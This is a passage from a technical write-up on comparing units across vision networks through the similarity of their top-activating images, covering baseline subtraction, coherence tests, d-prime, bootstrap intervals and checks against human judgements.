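Subtracting one number from every term assumes that both units' images are about as close to random images as random images are to each other. Bland photographs may be closer. Let $u_A$ be the mean similarity between A's images and random probe images, and $u_B$ the same for B. Subtracting the probe set's mean embedding from every embedding, without rescaling the results to length one, changes the terms as follows:

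$$S_{\text{cross}} \to S_{\text{cross}} - u_A - u_B + b, \qquad S_A \to S_A - 2u_A + b, \qquad S_B \to S_B - 2u_B + b$$

When $u_A$ and $u_B$ equal $b$, the longer formula is the same as subtracting $b$. If $u_A$ is 0.56 instead, the cross term becomes 0.04 and the self terms become 0.18 and 0.20, so the arithmetic ratio falls from 0.40 to 0.21. It is worth computing $u_A$ and $u_B$ for each pair and using the longer formula whenever they differ noticeably from $b$.

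### The cosine between mean embeddings is already a ratio

The cosine between two mean embeddings divides the cross-similarity by the lengths of the means, and these lengths depend on the self-similarities. The squared length of A's mean is the average of all $k^2$ dot products between its embeddings. Of these, $k$ compare an image with itself and equal 1. The other $k(k-1)$ have an average of $S_A$, so

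$$\|\bar a\|^2 = \frac{1}{k} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right) S_A$$

The cosine is therefore the geometric ratio, except that each self-similarity now includes the comparisons of images with themselves:

$$\cos(\bar a, \bar b) = \frac{S_{\text{cross}}}{\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{k} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right) S_A\right)\left(\frac{1}{k} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right) S_B\right)}}$$

For $k = 10$, the squared lengths in the example are 0.82 and 0.73, and the cosine is 0.78. The cosine would be 0.69 for $k = 2$, and it approaches 0.80 as $k$ grows. Scores with different $k$ are therefore not quite comparable, even if the self-similarities stay the same.

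*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* defines the similarity of two units as this cosine, so its scores already include the correction if the embeddings have length one. Dividing those scores by self-similarity would apply the correction twice. In the example, 0.78 divided by 0.75 gives 1.03, even though the two units are far from identical.

*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) uses the same cosine to compare a language model's neuron before the model was pruned and after it was retrained. The researchers listed the tokens (words or pieces of words) that activated the neuron most at each stage, averaged the word embeddings in each list, and took a cosine above 0.5 as a sign of a meaningful relationship. That threshold wouldn't work for CLIP, because even two sets of random images can have a cosine of about 0.90, as calculated earlier.

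Centring the embeddings first removes this problem but makes the comparisons of images with themselves matter more. If both units' images are as close to the mean as typical images are, the squared lengths in the example fall to 0.32 and 0.23, and the cosine between the centred means is 0.37. The geometric ratio, which excludes comparisons of images with themselves, is 0.41.

### Units with random images get a ratio of 1

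If two units' top-activating images are no more alike than random photographs, both self-similarities and the cross-similarity are 0.50, and the ratio is 1. The units have nothing in common, but they rank above the pair in the worked example.

Subtracting the baseline turns this ratio into 0/0. Sampling error keeps the terms from being exactly zero, so the result can be any number. For example, with a baseline of 0.5, a cross-similarity of 0.502 and self-similarities of 0.503 and 0.499, the arithmetic ratio is 0.002/0.001, or 2. The geometric ratio is undefined because one self-similarity is negative after subtraction. If both are negative, their product is positive and the formula returns an ordinary-looking number, so code should check the sign of each one separately.

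The remedy is to test each unit for coherence before computing any ratio. The threshold is the self-similarity that only 1 percent of 1,000 random sets of $k$ probe images exceed. If that value is 0.56, units A and B both pass. A pair with a unit below the threshold gets no ratio, and the report should give the number of such pairs. Setting their ratio to zero would wrongly count them as evidence that the networks disagree. Li and colleagues' plots show how easily a missing value can be confused with a zero, because between-network similarity is undefined for clusters with neurons from only one network, yet it is plotted as 0.

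A unit can also fail the test because of the encoder. If the encoder's embeddings of photographs from one class are hardly more alike than those from different classes, a unit that responds to exactly that class will have a self-similarity only slightly above the baseline. Herzog and Wang discuss this overlap between classes. If the unit passes with a second encoder, the better conclusion is that the first encoder cannot measure it.

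### Shared images raise only the numerator

When two units have some of the same top-activating images, each shared image's comparison with itself enters the cross-similarity but not the self-similarities. Take two units with identical sets of 10 images and a self-similarity of 0.80. Of the 100 cross-comparisons, 10 equal 1 and the other 90 average 0.80:

$$S_{\text{cross}} = \frac{10 \cdot 1 + 90 \cdot 0.80}{100} = 0.82, \qquad R = \frac{0.82}{0.80} = 1.025$$

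After subtracting the baseline, the ratio is 0.32/0.30, or 1.07. Readers can at least see that something is wrong when the ratio exceeds 1, but partial overlap is harder to notice. If units A and B share five of their 10 images and the other 95 image pairs have an average similarity of 0.60, the cross-similarity is 0.62. The shared images raise the raw ratio only from 0.80 to 0.83, but they raise the baseline-subtracted ratio from 0.40 to 0.48.

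Leaving out every comparison of an image with itself fixes both cases. The identical sets then score exactly 1, and the partly overlapping sets score 0.40. Drawing each unit's images from a separate part of the probe set, as suggested earlier, has the same effect and also keeps the shared images from influencing the other comparisons.

The cosine between means, by contrast, is exactly 1 for identical sets, because both its numerator and its denominator include the comparisons of images with themselves. For two units that respond to the same thing but have no images in common, it is 0.80/0.82, or 0.98. Removing the overlap therefore lowers this score slightly even for a perfect match.

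*Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of neurons in monkey visual cortex, separates images in a similar way. It describes each neuron by the 15 images that most activate a model of it, embeds those images in six ways, including with DINOv3 and through captions, and tests whether the same neurons are similar in every space. The researchers grouped the neurons using seven of the images and computed the correlations from the other eight, so that the grouping could not produce the agreement by itself. This split makes the correlations less precise, because eight images form only 28 different pairs, compared with 105 for all 15.

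### A unit for two things compared with a unit for one

The ratio can be high even when one unit responds to something the other ignores. Suppose unit D responds only to dogs, while half of unit M's images show dogs and half show cars. Images of the same kind have a similarity of 0.80, images of different kinds have a similarity of 0.50, and the number of images is large. D's self-similarity is then 0.80. Half of the pairs within M are of the same kind, as are half of the pairs between D and M, so M's self-similarity and the cross-similarity are both 0.65. The ratio is 0.90 with either average, although half of M's images show cars.

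Subtracting the baseline gives

$$R_{\text{geo}}^{(b)} = \frac{0.65 - 0.50}{\sqrt{(0.65 - 0.50)(0.80 - 0.50)}} = \frac{0.15}{0.212} = 0.71$$

The arithmetic version gives 0.67. The value 0.71 is $1/\sqrt{2}$, the same as the correlation between a pure neuron and one that mixes two features equally. How much the ratio falls depends on the proportions of M's images:

| Share of dogs in M | Cross-similarity | M's self-similarity | Geometric ratio | After subtracting the baseline |
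|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

Baseline subtraction spreads the scores out, but a minority of cars still has little effect on the ratio, which is 0.97 when one in five images shows a car. A score of 0.71 is also ambiguous, because two coherent units with related but different subjects, such as wolves and dogs, could produce it.

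Looking at all the similarities instead of their mean resolves the ambiguity. M's self-similarities fall into two groups, around 0.80 and around 0.50, while a coherent unit with the same mean has most of its values near 0.65. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) compares full distributions in this way for metamers, images optimised to produce the same activations in a network as a reference image. It plots the distances between pairs of reference activations, between pairs of metamer activations, and between reference and metamer activations, because medians alone would miss differences in skewness.

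If the histogram has two peaks, the next step is to cluster M's images and compute a baseline-subtracted ratio for each cluster. The dog cluster scores 1 against D and the car cluster scores 0. We can then say that D matches half of M, which is more useful than reporting only 0.71.

Sometimes the missing half is in another unit. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) gives the example of one network that represents a dog's ears and snout as a single concept and another that represents them as two. This lowers the best single match, even though both networks contain the same information. With the similarities used above, the combined unit would score 0.71 against either the ear unit or the snout unit. Pooling equal numbers of images from those two units gives a set whose self-similarity and cross-similarity with the combined unit are both 0.65, so the ratio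 rises to 1.

With enough units to choose from, some pooled combination will fit by chance. Researchers should use one set of images to choose which units to pool and another to compute the ratio.

### The d-prime measure for neurons in visual cortex

Neuroscientists use a different scale to test whether a neuron's preferred images are coherent. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026), Karantzas, Franke and colleagues recorded neurons in macaque V1 and V4, an early and an intermediate area of visual cortex, and trained networks to predict the neurons' responses. This let them rank 200,000 computer-rendered scenes for every neuron, far more than an animal could view.

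They embedded the scenes with DreamSim and collected two sets of cosine similarities for each neuron: those among its top 10 images, and those between the top 10 and 10 random images. The measure d-prime expresses how far apart the two sets are, relative to their spread. In its usual form it is

$$d' = \frac{m_{\text{self}} - m_{\text{random}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{\text{self}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{random}}^2)/2}}$$

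where $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each set. If every standard deviation in the worked example is 0.10, unit A has a d-prime of (0.80 − 0.50)/0.10 = 3 and unit B has 2. Karantzas and colleagues treated values below 0.5 as low.

The researchers restricted this analysis to neurons with graded responses, excluding those that respond strongly to only a few images. The values were significantly higher than those for random sets of images in both areas. After correction for the number of tests, the result held for each of the 168 V4 neurons and for 293 of the 315 V1 neurons. They had masked every image to the region that the neurons respond to and equalised its contrast. A shared mask makes all images look more alike, so a baseline from unmasked images would have exaggerated the coherence.

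d-prime handles random images well. A unit with random images scores about 0, where the raw ratio gives 1 and the baseline-subtracted ratio is undefined. That makes it a good test of coherence, to run before computing a ratio. The 45 similarities among 10 images are not independent, though, because each image takes part in nine of them. A significance test that treats them as 45 separate observations will be too lenient, and comparing the unit's d-prime with those of many random sets of 10 avoids this.

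We can also compute d-prime for a pair of units by using their cross-similarities in place of the self-similarities. In the worked example this gives (0.60 − 0.50)/0.10 = 1. This score has the same defect as raw cross-similarity. A perfectly matched pair of stripe units with self-similarities of 0.55 would get only 0.5, while the strawberry and raspberry units would get 2. Dividing the pair's d-prime by the average d-prime within the two units corrects for this. In the worked example the result is 1/2.5 = 0.40, the same as the baseline-subtracted ratio. The two ratios are equal whenever all the standard deviations are equal.

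If the standard deviations were 0.20 instead of 0.10, every d-prime would halve, but the ratio would stay at 0.40. The ratio therefore measures how close a match is, while d-prime measures how clearly the match stands out from the scatter of individual images.

Karantzas and colleagues also looked at the 10 images that activated each neuron least. These were about as coherent as the top 10, and 281 of the 315 V1 neurons passed the test on them. Within one area, the images that most excited one neuron could resemble those that most suppressed another. Units in artificial networks whose activations go well below their resting value may behave similarly, so it makes sense to compute a second ratio for their least-activating images. Two such units could score 0.9 on the images that excite them and 0.1 on those that suppress them. The second ratio is meaningless for units that are inactive on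 most images, because their least-activating images would be an arbitrary choice among thousands with zero activation.

### Correcting correlations for unreliability

The geometric ratio has the same form as a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904. Errors of measurement lower the correlation between two tests. If $r_{xx}$ is the reliability of the first test, meaning the correlation between two separate measurements with it, and $r_{yy}$ is the reliability of the second, the corrected correlation is

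$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx} \, r_{yy}}}$$

With reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70 and an observed correlation of 0.60, the corrected value is 0.80, exactly as in the worked example.

The analogy also explains how the cosine between means relates to the ratio. Suppose one takes two separate sets of $k$ images from unit A, each with self-similarity $S_A$ and with the same average similarity between the sets. The cosine between their means is

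$$\frac{S_A}{\|\bar a\|^2} = \frac{k S_A}{1 + (k-1) S_A}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives the reliability of an average of $k$ measurements. For $k = 10$, it is 0.976 for unit A and 0.959 for unit B. Dividing the cosine of 0.78 by the geometric mean of these two reliabilities gives 0.80, the geometric ratio. So the ratio is the mean-embedding cosine corrected for the small number of images.

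Spearman's correction estimates the correlation that two tests would have without measurement error. That interpretation only partly applies to the self-versus-cross ratio, because variety among a unit's images is often not error. A unit that responds to both dogs and cars has varied images because of what it responds to, and further sampling would not make them uniform. A ratio of 0.80 therefore doesn't estimate how similar A and B would be if they were perfectly coherent.

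Both corrected values can exceed 1. Spearman's exceeds 1 when the errors in the two tests are related, which raises $r_{xy}$ but not the reliabilities. Shared images can push the self-versus-cross ratio above 1 in the same way.

Real neurons respond differently each time the same image is shown, which is unreliability in the original sense. Karantzas and colleagues repeated each test image 20 to 50 times in the monkey recordings and correlated their models' predictions with the average response. Averaging reduces the noise before the comparison, so they didn't need to divide by a reliability that might be close to zero. A trained vision network usually returns the same activation every time it processes an image, so comparisons of its units don't have this kind of noise, but they still depend on which images are in the probe set.

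### Ranks as an alternative

Another way to remove the baseline's effect is to replace similarities with ranks. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) uses CLIP to measure how closely the 100 class names of the image dataset CIFAR-100 are related. The raw cosine similarities were unevenly distributed, so for each class the researchers ranked all the others by distance and divided the ranks by the number of classes.

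For units, one would rank the cross-similarity of A and B among A's cross-similarities with every unit in the second network. If B comes 5th out of 1,000, it is closer to A than 99.5 percent of the candidates. The stripe units from the beginning of this section would rank high, because their cross-similarity of 0.55 is compared only with A's other scores, which are also low.

Ranks discard the size of the differences between candidates, so the 1st and 50th may differ by only 0.01. Some unit always ranks first, even if nothing in the second network resembles A. The rank of B among A's candidates can also differ from the rank of A among B's. Ranks are therefore most useful alongside the baseline-subtracted ratio, because a high rank with a low ratio suggests that B is only the best of several poor matches.

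### Averaging over many pairs

A summary of many pairs can average their ratios or divide the average numerator by the average denominator. Write $N_p$ and $D_p$ for the numerator and denominator of pair $p$ after subtracting the baseline, out of $n$ pairs:

$$\text{mean of ratios} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_p \frac{N_p}{D_p}, \qquad \text{ratio of means} = \frac{\sum_p N_p}{\sum_p D_p}$$

The pair in the worked example has a ratio of 0.10/0.25 = 0.40. A second pair, whose units are barely coherent, might have a ratio of 0.02/0.01 = 2. The mean of the two ratios is 1.20, which is not close to either pair's ratio. The ratio of the means is 0.06/0.13, or 0.46.

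The ratio of means is an average of the individual ratios, weighted by their denominators, so the first pair in the example has 25 times the weight of the second. Giving the most weight to the most coherent units keeps incoherent units from dominating the summary, but it also makes the summary higher than the ratio of a typical pair if coherent units match better than others. The median ratio among the pairs that pass the coherence test avoids both problems. A large gap between the median and the ratio of means suggests that agreement depends on coherence.

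The gap may grow with model size, because the unmatched neurons that Dravid and colleagues studied became less selective in larger models. Less selective neurons tend to have self-similarities close to the baseline, so larger models will probably have more pairs with small denominators. Comparisons between models of different sizes should therefore report the share of pairs that pass the test at each size.

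### Small denominators

Subtracting the baseline makes the ratio easier to interpret but less stable, because it divides a small difference by another small difference. Suppose the numerator and the denominator each have a standard error of 0.02 and the errors are independent. A common approximation for the standard error of a ratio $N/D$ is

$$\text{SE} \approx \left|\frac{N}{D}\right| \sqrt{\left(\frac{\text{SE}_N}{N}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\text{SE}_D}{D}\right)^2}$$

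For the worked example, with $N = 0.10$ and $D = 0.25$, this gives 0.40 ± 0.09. A pair with $N = 0.016$ and $D = 0.04$ has the same ratio, but its standard error is 0.54. The approximation is poor when the denominator is only two standard errors from zero, as it is here, so the 0.54 mainly shows that the data cannot determine the second pair's ratio.

Errors in the baseline affect every pair at once. If the true baseline in the example were 0.52 instead of 0.50, the ratio would be 0.08/0.23, or 0.35. If it were 0.48, the ratio would be 0.44. This error is easy to make negligible by estimating the baseline from many pairs of random images. With a standard deviation of 0.10 between pairs, 10,000 separate pairs give a standard error of 0.001.

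### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data many times and recomputing the result. For the ratio, the things to redraw are images, not similarities. Ten images per unit give 100 cross-similarities, but these come from only 20 images. Suppose the similarities have a standard deviation of 0.10, and that a third of their variance comes from the choice of A's image, a third from the choice of B's image, and a third from the particular combination. The standard error of the cross-similarity is then

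$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01}{3}\left(\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{100}\right)} = 0.026$$

Treating the 100 values as independent would give 0.010, and the interval would be less than half as wide as it should be.

A bootstrap for one pair of units works as follows:

1. Draw $k$ images with replacement from A's top-activating images, and $k$ from B's.
2. Recompute the cross-similarity and both self-similarities, leaving out every comparison between an image and itself or its copies.
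3. Compute the baseline-subtracted ratio.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, sort the ratios, and take the 25th and the 975th as the ends of a 95 percent interval.

Step 2 matters because drawing with replacement produces repeats. With $k = 10$, an average of a tenth of the pairs in a resampled set are two copies of the same image. Counting these pairs would raise A's self-similarity from 0.80 to 0.82 and B's from 0.70 to 0.73, so the repeats alone would lower the ratio from 0.40 to about 0.36.

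Some resamples may have a denominator at or below zero. Dropping them silently would make the interval too narrow. If they make up more than a few percent of the resamples, it is more accurate to report the ratio as undetermined and give the cross-similarity and self-similarities on their own.

This procedure treats each unit's list of top images as fixed, but a different probe set would have produced a different list. *Can neurons speak?* (2026) tests this kind of stability by selecting the 20 most relevant SAE features for each of three types of inhibitory neuron, then repeating the selection in 200 bootstrap resamples. On average, 18.4, 17.7 and 19.3 of the original 20 features reappeared for the three types, and no resample recovered fewer than 15.

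One can do the same for images by resampling the whole probe set, selecting the top images again and recomputing the ratio. A resample contains only about 63 percent of the original images, so its top 20 distinct images extend to about 32nd place in the original ranking. The resampled sets are therefore slightly less coherent than the original, and the interval may be centred slightly away from the original ratio. Its width is still informative, especially for units whose activations fall off steeply after the first few images.

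For a whole layer, the choice of units also adds uncertainty. When Dravid and colleagues estimated how many neurons respond to a single feature, they evaluated five groups of 100 matched neurons and five of unmatched ones at each model size, which shows how much the estimate varies between groups. A bootstrap can estimate this kind of variation by resampling pairs of units. If several units are near-copies, as with the hundred or more dog units in ResNet50v2, the bootstrap should resample whole groups of similar units, because repeated copies of the same match add little evidence.

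## Whether the scores agree with human judgements

A ratio with a narrow bootstrap interval is stable, but it can still mislead if the encoder groups images differently from the people who read the result. Researchers have tested whether encoders rank pairs of photographs as people do. They have also tested whether the individual units with the highest scores are those whose top-activating images people find most alike. For a comparison of networks, people should also see the same thing in the top-activating images of two units from different networks when that pair gets a high score.

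### Odd-one-out choices

THINGS is a collection of photographs of 1,854 objects, for which researchers have gathered 4.7 million human judgements. In each trial, a person sees three photographs and picks the one least like the other two. Researchers can run the same test on an encoder by computing the similarity of each pair of images and choosing the image outside the most similar pair. If a dog and a wolf have a similarity of 0.70, the dog and a car 0.45, and the wolf and the car 0.40, the choice is the car. Guessing would match people's answers 33.3 percent of the time. Because people often disagree with each other, the realistic maximum is about 66.7 percent.

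Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, gave this test to several encoders, using SigLIP as the example of one trained on captions. They also collected a new set of odd-one-out choices, called Levels, from 473 people. Its triplets contain images from three different categories, three images from one category, or two from one category and one from another. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which each encoder made the same choice as people.

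| | THINGS | Levels: three categories | Levels: one category | Levels: two images against one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 43.2 | 46.9 | 53.4 | 82.0 |
| DINOv2 | 51.2 | 57.4 | 57.7 | 89.7 |
| SigLIP after training on simulated human choices | 62.5 | 68.5 | 60.9 | 93.8 |
| Human ceiling | 66.7 | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

For Levels, the ceiling is how often one person agreed with the majority of the others who saw the same triplet. An encoder can exceed this ceiling because a majority's choice is easier to predict than an individual's.

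Both encoders do well in the last column, which is the closest to telling a dog unit from a car unit. In the column for one category, which is closer to telling apart two units that both respond to dogs, SigLIP agrees with people on only about half of the triplets.

Much of the gap between SigLIP and people comes from how cosine similarity weights the embedding, not from missing information. Muttenthaler and colleagues left SigLIP's weights unchanged and fitted a linear transformation of its embeddings to the THINGS choices. Accuracy on THINGS rose from 43.2 to 61.5 percent. The same transformation raised the rank correlation with people from 0.28 to 0.74 on a separate collection of photographs, which people had arranged on a screen by similarity.

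Applying such a transformation before comparing units can remove detail. On triplets from a single category, it lowered DINOv2's accuracy from 57.7 to 55.7 percent and a small classifier's from 51.3 to 43.4 percent. THINGS mostly records broad differences between kinds of objects, so a transformation fitted to it may suppress the breed, pose or texture that a unit responds to.

These figures describe an older generation of encoders. SigLIP dates from 2023, and the human comparisons cover neither SigLIP 2 nor OpenAI's original CLIP.

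### Matching objects by their similarities alone

Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*, tested CLIP models on THINGS. They estimated how different people judge each pair of its 1,854 objects to be, about 1.7 million pairs in all, and correlated these estimates with the distances between the objects' embeddings. The correlation was about 0.5 for CLIP models and about 0.4 for both ordinary classifiers and most encoders trained on images alone.

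Broad categories alone can produce a correlation like this. A network that separates animals from vehicles would get a moderate score even if it placed the animals in no sensible order. Takahashi and colleagues therefore used a stricter test that hides which embedding belongs to which object. It looks for the assignment $\Gamma$ that best preserves distances:

$$\min_{\Gamma} \sum_{i,j,k,l} (D_{ij} - D'_{kl})^2 \, \Gamma_{ik} \, \Gamma_{jl}$$

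Here $D_{ij}$ is the distance between objects $i$ and $j$ in human judgements, $D'_{kl}$ is the distance between embeddings $k$ and $l$, and $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the weight on matching object $i$ with embedding $k$. If people judge a violin and a cello to be similar, the network embeddings matched to them should also be close.

Three CLIP models matched about 20 percent of the objects correctly, or roughly 370, while guessing would match about one. They put around half of the objects in the right broad category, compared with about 15 percent by chance. All three were trained on different data from OpenAI's CLIP models. Most other networks scored near chance, including many trained on labels or captions.

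A low result on this test is weak evidence against an encoder, because the search for $\Gamma$ can end at a poor solution. Takahashi and colleagues ran the search 500 times and kept the solution with the most correct matches. Most networks trained with labels or captions then reached about 10 percent, while the best encoder trained on images alone reached 1.5 percent.

They conclude that language helps a network learn fine distinctions between objects. However, their image-only encoders did not include DINOv2, which matched human judgements more often than SigLIP did in the tests by Muttenthaler and colleagues. The results support using CLIP for broad comparisons of objects, but they don't show that an encoder needs to be trained on captions.

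### Encoders trained on human judgements

DreamSim, which combines CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO models, was trained on human judgements. People saw a reference image and two others, and chose which of the two was more similar to the reference.

Plain CLIP and DreamSim can give nearly the same results when the images differ widely in quality. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025), 1,893 people tried to reproduce a target picture by writing prompts for an image generator. The researchers scored more than 300,000 generated images by CLIP similarity to the target, then repeated the analysis with DreamSim. The two measures were highly correlated and led to the same findings. But this shows agreement between two related encoders, since DreamSim contains relatives of CLIP, and the findings were averages over many people and images.

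Even when the scores rank pairs correctly, equal differences in score may not mean equal differences to people. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025) had pairs of people describe abstract tangram shapes. It measured how alike the shapes were with a version of CLIP fine-tuned on tangrams, after validating the measure against human judgements. As the similarity between two shapes rose, people's descriptions of them became more alike at an increasing rate, and a curve fitted the relationship better than a straight line. A step from 0.8 to 0.9 may therefore mean more to people than a step from 0.5 to 0.6. Rank correlations avoid this problem because they use only the order of the scores.

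Training on human judgements also changes similarities within a category. Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of an image classifier to imitate a larger model's similarities, but for one copy they first adjusted the larger model to fit human choices. They then selected 200 pairs of images on which the two copies disagreed most, with both images in each pair from the same ImageNet category. Half the pairs were more alike for one copy and half for the other. They asked 49 people to rate how similar each pair was in content, on a scale from 1 to 5.

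The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the similarities from the human-adjusted copy and −0.12 with those from the other copy. Each of the 49 raters gave higher average ratings to the pairs that were closer in the human-adjusted copy.

These correlations don't apply to ordinary image pairs, because the researchers chose the pairs for maximum disagreement. They also told raters to ignore superficial features, but the unadjusted copy seemed to separate images by such features, for example colour against black and white. If a unit responds to black-and-white photographs, the unadjusted copy may therefore be the better encoder for comparing it, even though it agreed less with these raters.

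Training on human judgements of objects also barely improves agreement with people about low-level properties. It changed SigLIP's agreement by less than one percentage point for every type of small image patch with distortions such as blur, which are closer to what early layers respond to.

### Which unit's images look more alike

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* compares its MonoSemanticity score with human judgements of single units. For each of 1,000 questions, participants saw two grids, each with the 16 top-activating images of one unit, and were asked, "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" Three of the 71 participants answered each question, and the majority answer was used. The units came from the last layer of a CLIP model, from two SAEs trained on that layer, and from an SAE trained on SigLIP.

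With DINOv2 as the encoder, people chose the unit with the higher score in 79.0 percent of cases. Agreement rose from 55.7 percent when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 93.5 percent when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9, though an appendix table gives 100 percent for that range.

The appendix also gives results with a CLIP model as the encoder:

| Difference between the two CLIP scores | Questions | Agreement with people |
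|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.1 | 231 | 55% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 224 | 81% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 215 | 93% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 197 | 96% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 132 | 93% |

These figures average 82 percent when weighted by the number of questions. DINOv2's in the same table average about 81 percent, so CLIP did at least as well. Most of the units came from a CLIP model, which could have biased CLIP's scores in their favour, but any such bias did not visibly reduce CLIP's agreement with people.

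The first row matters most in practice. With 231 questions, 55 percent is not clearly better than guessing, because the standard error is about 3.3 percentage points. Two units whose CLIP scores differ by less than 0.1 should count as tied. This threshold applies to the MonoSemanticity score, and a score with a different formula or baseline needs its own threshold.

Agreement is high in the lower rows because the questions are easier. A large difference in score usually means that one grid shows nothing but koalas, for example, while the other shows a mixture of unrelated things. The study is good evidence that the score separates coherent units from incoherent ones, but weaker evidence that it can rank two coherent units.

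The human judgements and the formula were also based on different images. People saw the top 16 from ImageNet's training set, while the score was an average over the 50,000 validation images, weighted by activation. As calculated earlier, weak activations can dominate that average, and the original CLIP neurons all get nearly the same DINOv2 score. The formula's choice between two of these neurons is therefore close to random, even if people see a clear difference. Scoring only the images that people see would remove this source of disagreement.

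### Predicting which image activates a unit

In another test, people use a unit's images to predict its response instead of rating the images. A person sees nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They then see two new images, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and guess which one activates the unit more. Each question has a right answer, unlike a rating of coherence.

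Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated this task with DreamSim and called the result the Machine Interpretability Score. Let $E_+$ and $E_-$ be the strongly and weakly activating sets, and let $s(q, E)$ be the mean similarity of a new image $q$ to a set. For the strong new image $q_+$ and the weak one $q_-$,

$$\Delta_+ = s(q_+, E_+) - s(q_+, E_-), \qquad \Delta_- = s(q_-, E_+) - s(q_-, E_-)$$

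$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The score is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks.

The paper gives $\alpha = 0.16$. With cosine similarities, $\Delta_+ - \Delta_-$ can't exceed 4, so multiplying by 0.16 would limit $p$ to 0.65, yet some units have scores of 0.99. The results therefore seem to come from dividing by 0.16. For example, if $q_+$ has mean similarities of 0.60 and 0.35 to the two sets, and $q_-$ has 0.38 and 0.40, the difference is $0.25 - (-0.02) = 0.27$. Dividing by 0.16 gives 1.69, which corresponds to a probability of 0.84.

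Across 767 units from nine models, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with earlier human results, which came from about 30 people per unit. The researchers estimated that even an ideal score would reach only about 0.82, because the number of human answers was limited. They fitted only one number, $\alpha$, using 5 percent of the units, so overfitting is unlikely.

They then used the scores to make predictions before collecting any answers. For GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, two convolutional classifiers, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. They gave these units to 236 new participants, who did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with random units in between.

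The choice of encoder had a large effect only at the level of individual units. Replacing DreamSim with two older measures of image similarity lowered the correlation across units to about 0.5 for LPIPS and 0.7 for DISTS. The correlation across whole-model averages stayed at about 0.98 for all three. An encoder that gives inaccurate scores for individual units can still rank networks almost perfectly, because its errors average out. A CLIP-based score that ranks networks sensibly may therefore still be wrong about many of their pairs of units.

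Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, had tried a similar approach a year earlier with LPIPS. Their interpretability index is a form of self-similarity, the average pairwise similarity of a unit's top five images. To check the similarity measure against people, they used it in the same kind of task to pick whichever of the two new images had the closest match among the nine strongly activating images.

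The measure predicted people's choices for early layers of a ResNet50 with an area under the curve of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It did worse in later layers, so Klindt and colleagues limited their main analysis to an early layer. The human answers test the similarity measure directly, but the index built on it only indirectly. Both studies predate the current encoders and neither tested plain CLIP, but they show that a measure can agree with people at one depth of a network and fail to at another.

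### Models as judges

Vision-language models can answer the same questions as people at lower cost, and Dravid and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge whether a neuron's images share one feature. But when a model's judgement disagrees with a score, the disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. The three models that compared grids for DUNE chose the older Semi-NMF units more often than DUNE's own, although the C-Score ranked DUNE's units higher. Only human answers to the same comparisons could show whether the models or the C-Score agreed more closely with people. Three models trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people.

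Muttenthaler and colleagues compared models and people directly by giving two Google models the Levels triplets, with nearly the same instructions that the human participants received.

| Agreement with the human majority | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | One person, against the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three categories | 55.0% | 61.3% | 61.9% |
| One category | 58.8% | 61.3% | 65.9% |
| Two images against one | 89.2% | 89.9% | 89.2% |

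Gemini 2.5 Pro did nearly as well as an individual person except on images from a single category. Both models have since been replaced, so these figures date from 2025 and current models may do better. The figures also cover only triplets of single images. A question about two grids of 20 images each is harder, and a model needs to be checked against people on that task before it replaces them.

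### What this implies for units in different networks

None of these experiments showed people units from two different networks, so their support for a cross-network score is indirect.

The tests on single images bear on cross-similarity, which is an average of image-to-image similarities. Averaging can turn a mediocre measure into a good one, but only if its errors are independent. Suppose CLIP's similarities correlate at 0.5 with people's. The errors then have three times the variance of the part that agrees with people. Suppose also that all image pairs from the same two units have the same true similarity, and that averaging over the two sets is worth 20 independent comparisons. If the errors are independent, the correlation for pairs of units becomes

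$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 3/20}} = 0.93$$

If half of the error variance is common to every comparison between the two units, for instance because all the images show the same kind of background, then

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1.5 + 1.5/20}} = 0.62$$

More images would barely improve the second figure. Top-activating images often share backgrounds, brand names or photographic styles, so only a direct test could rule out the lower figure.

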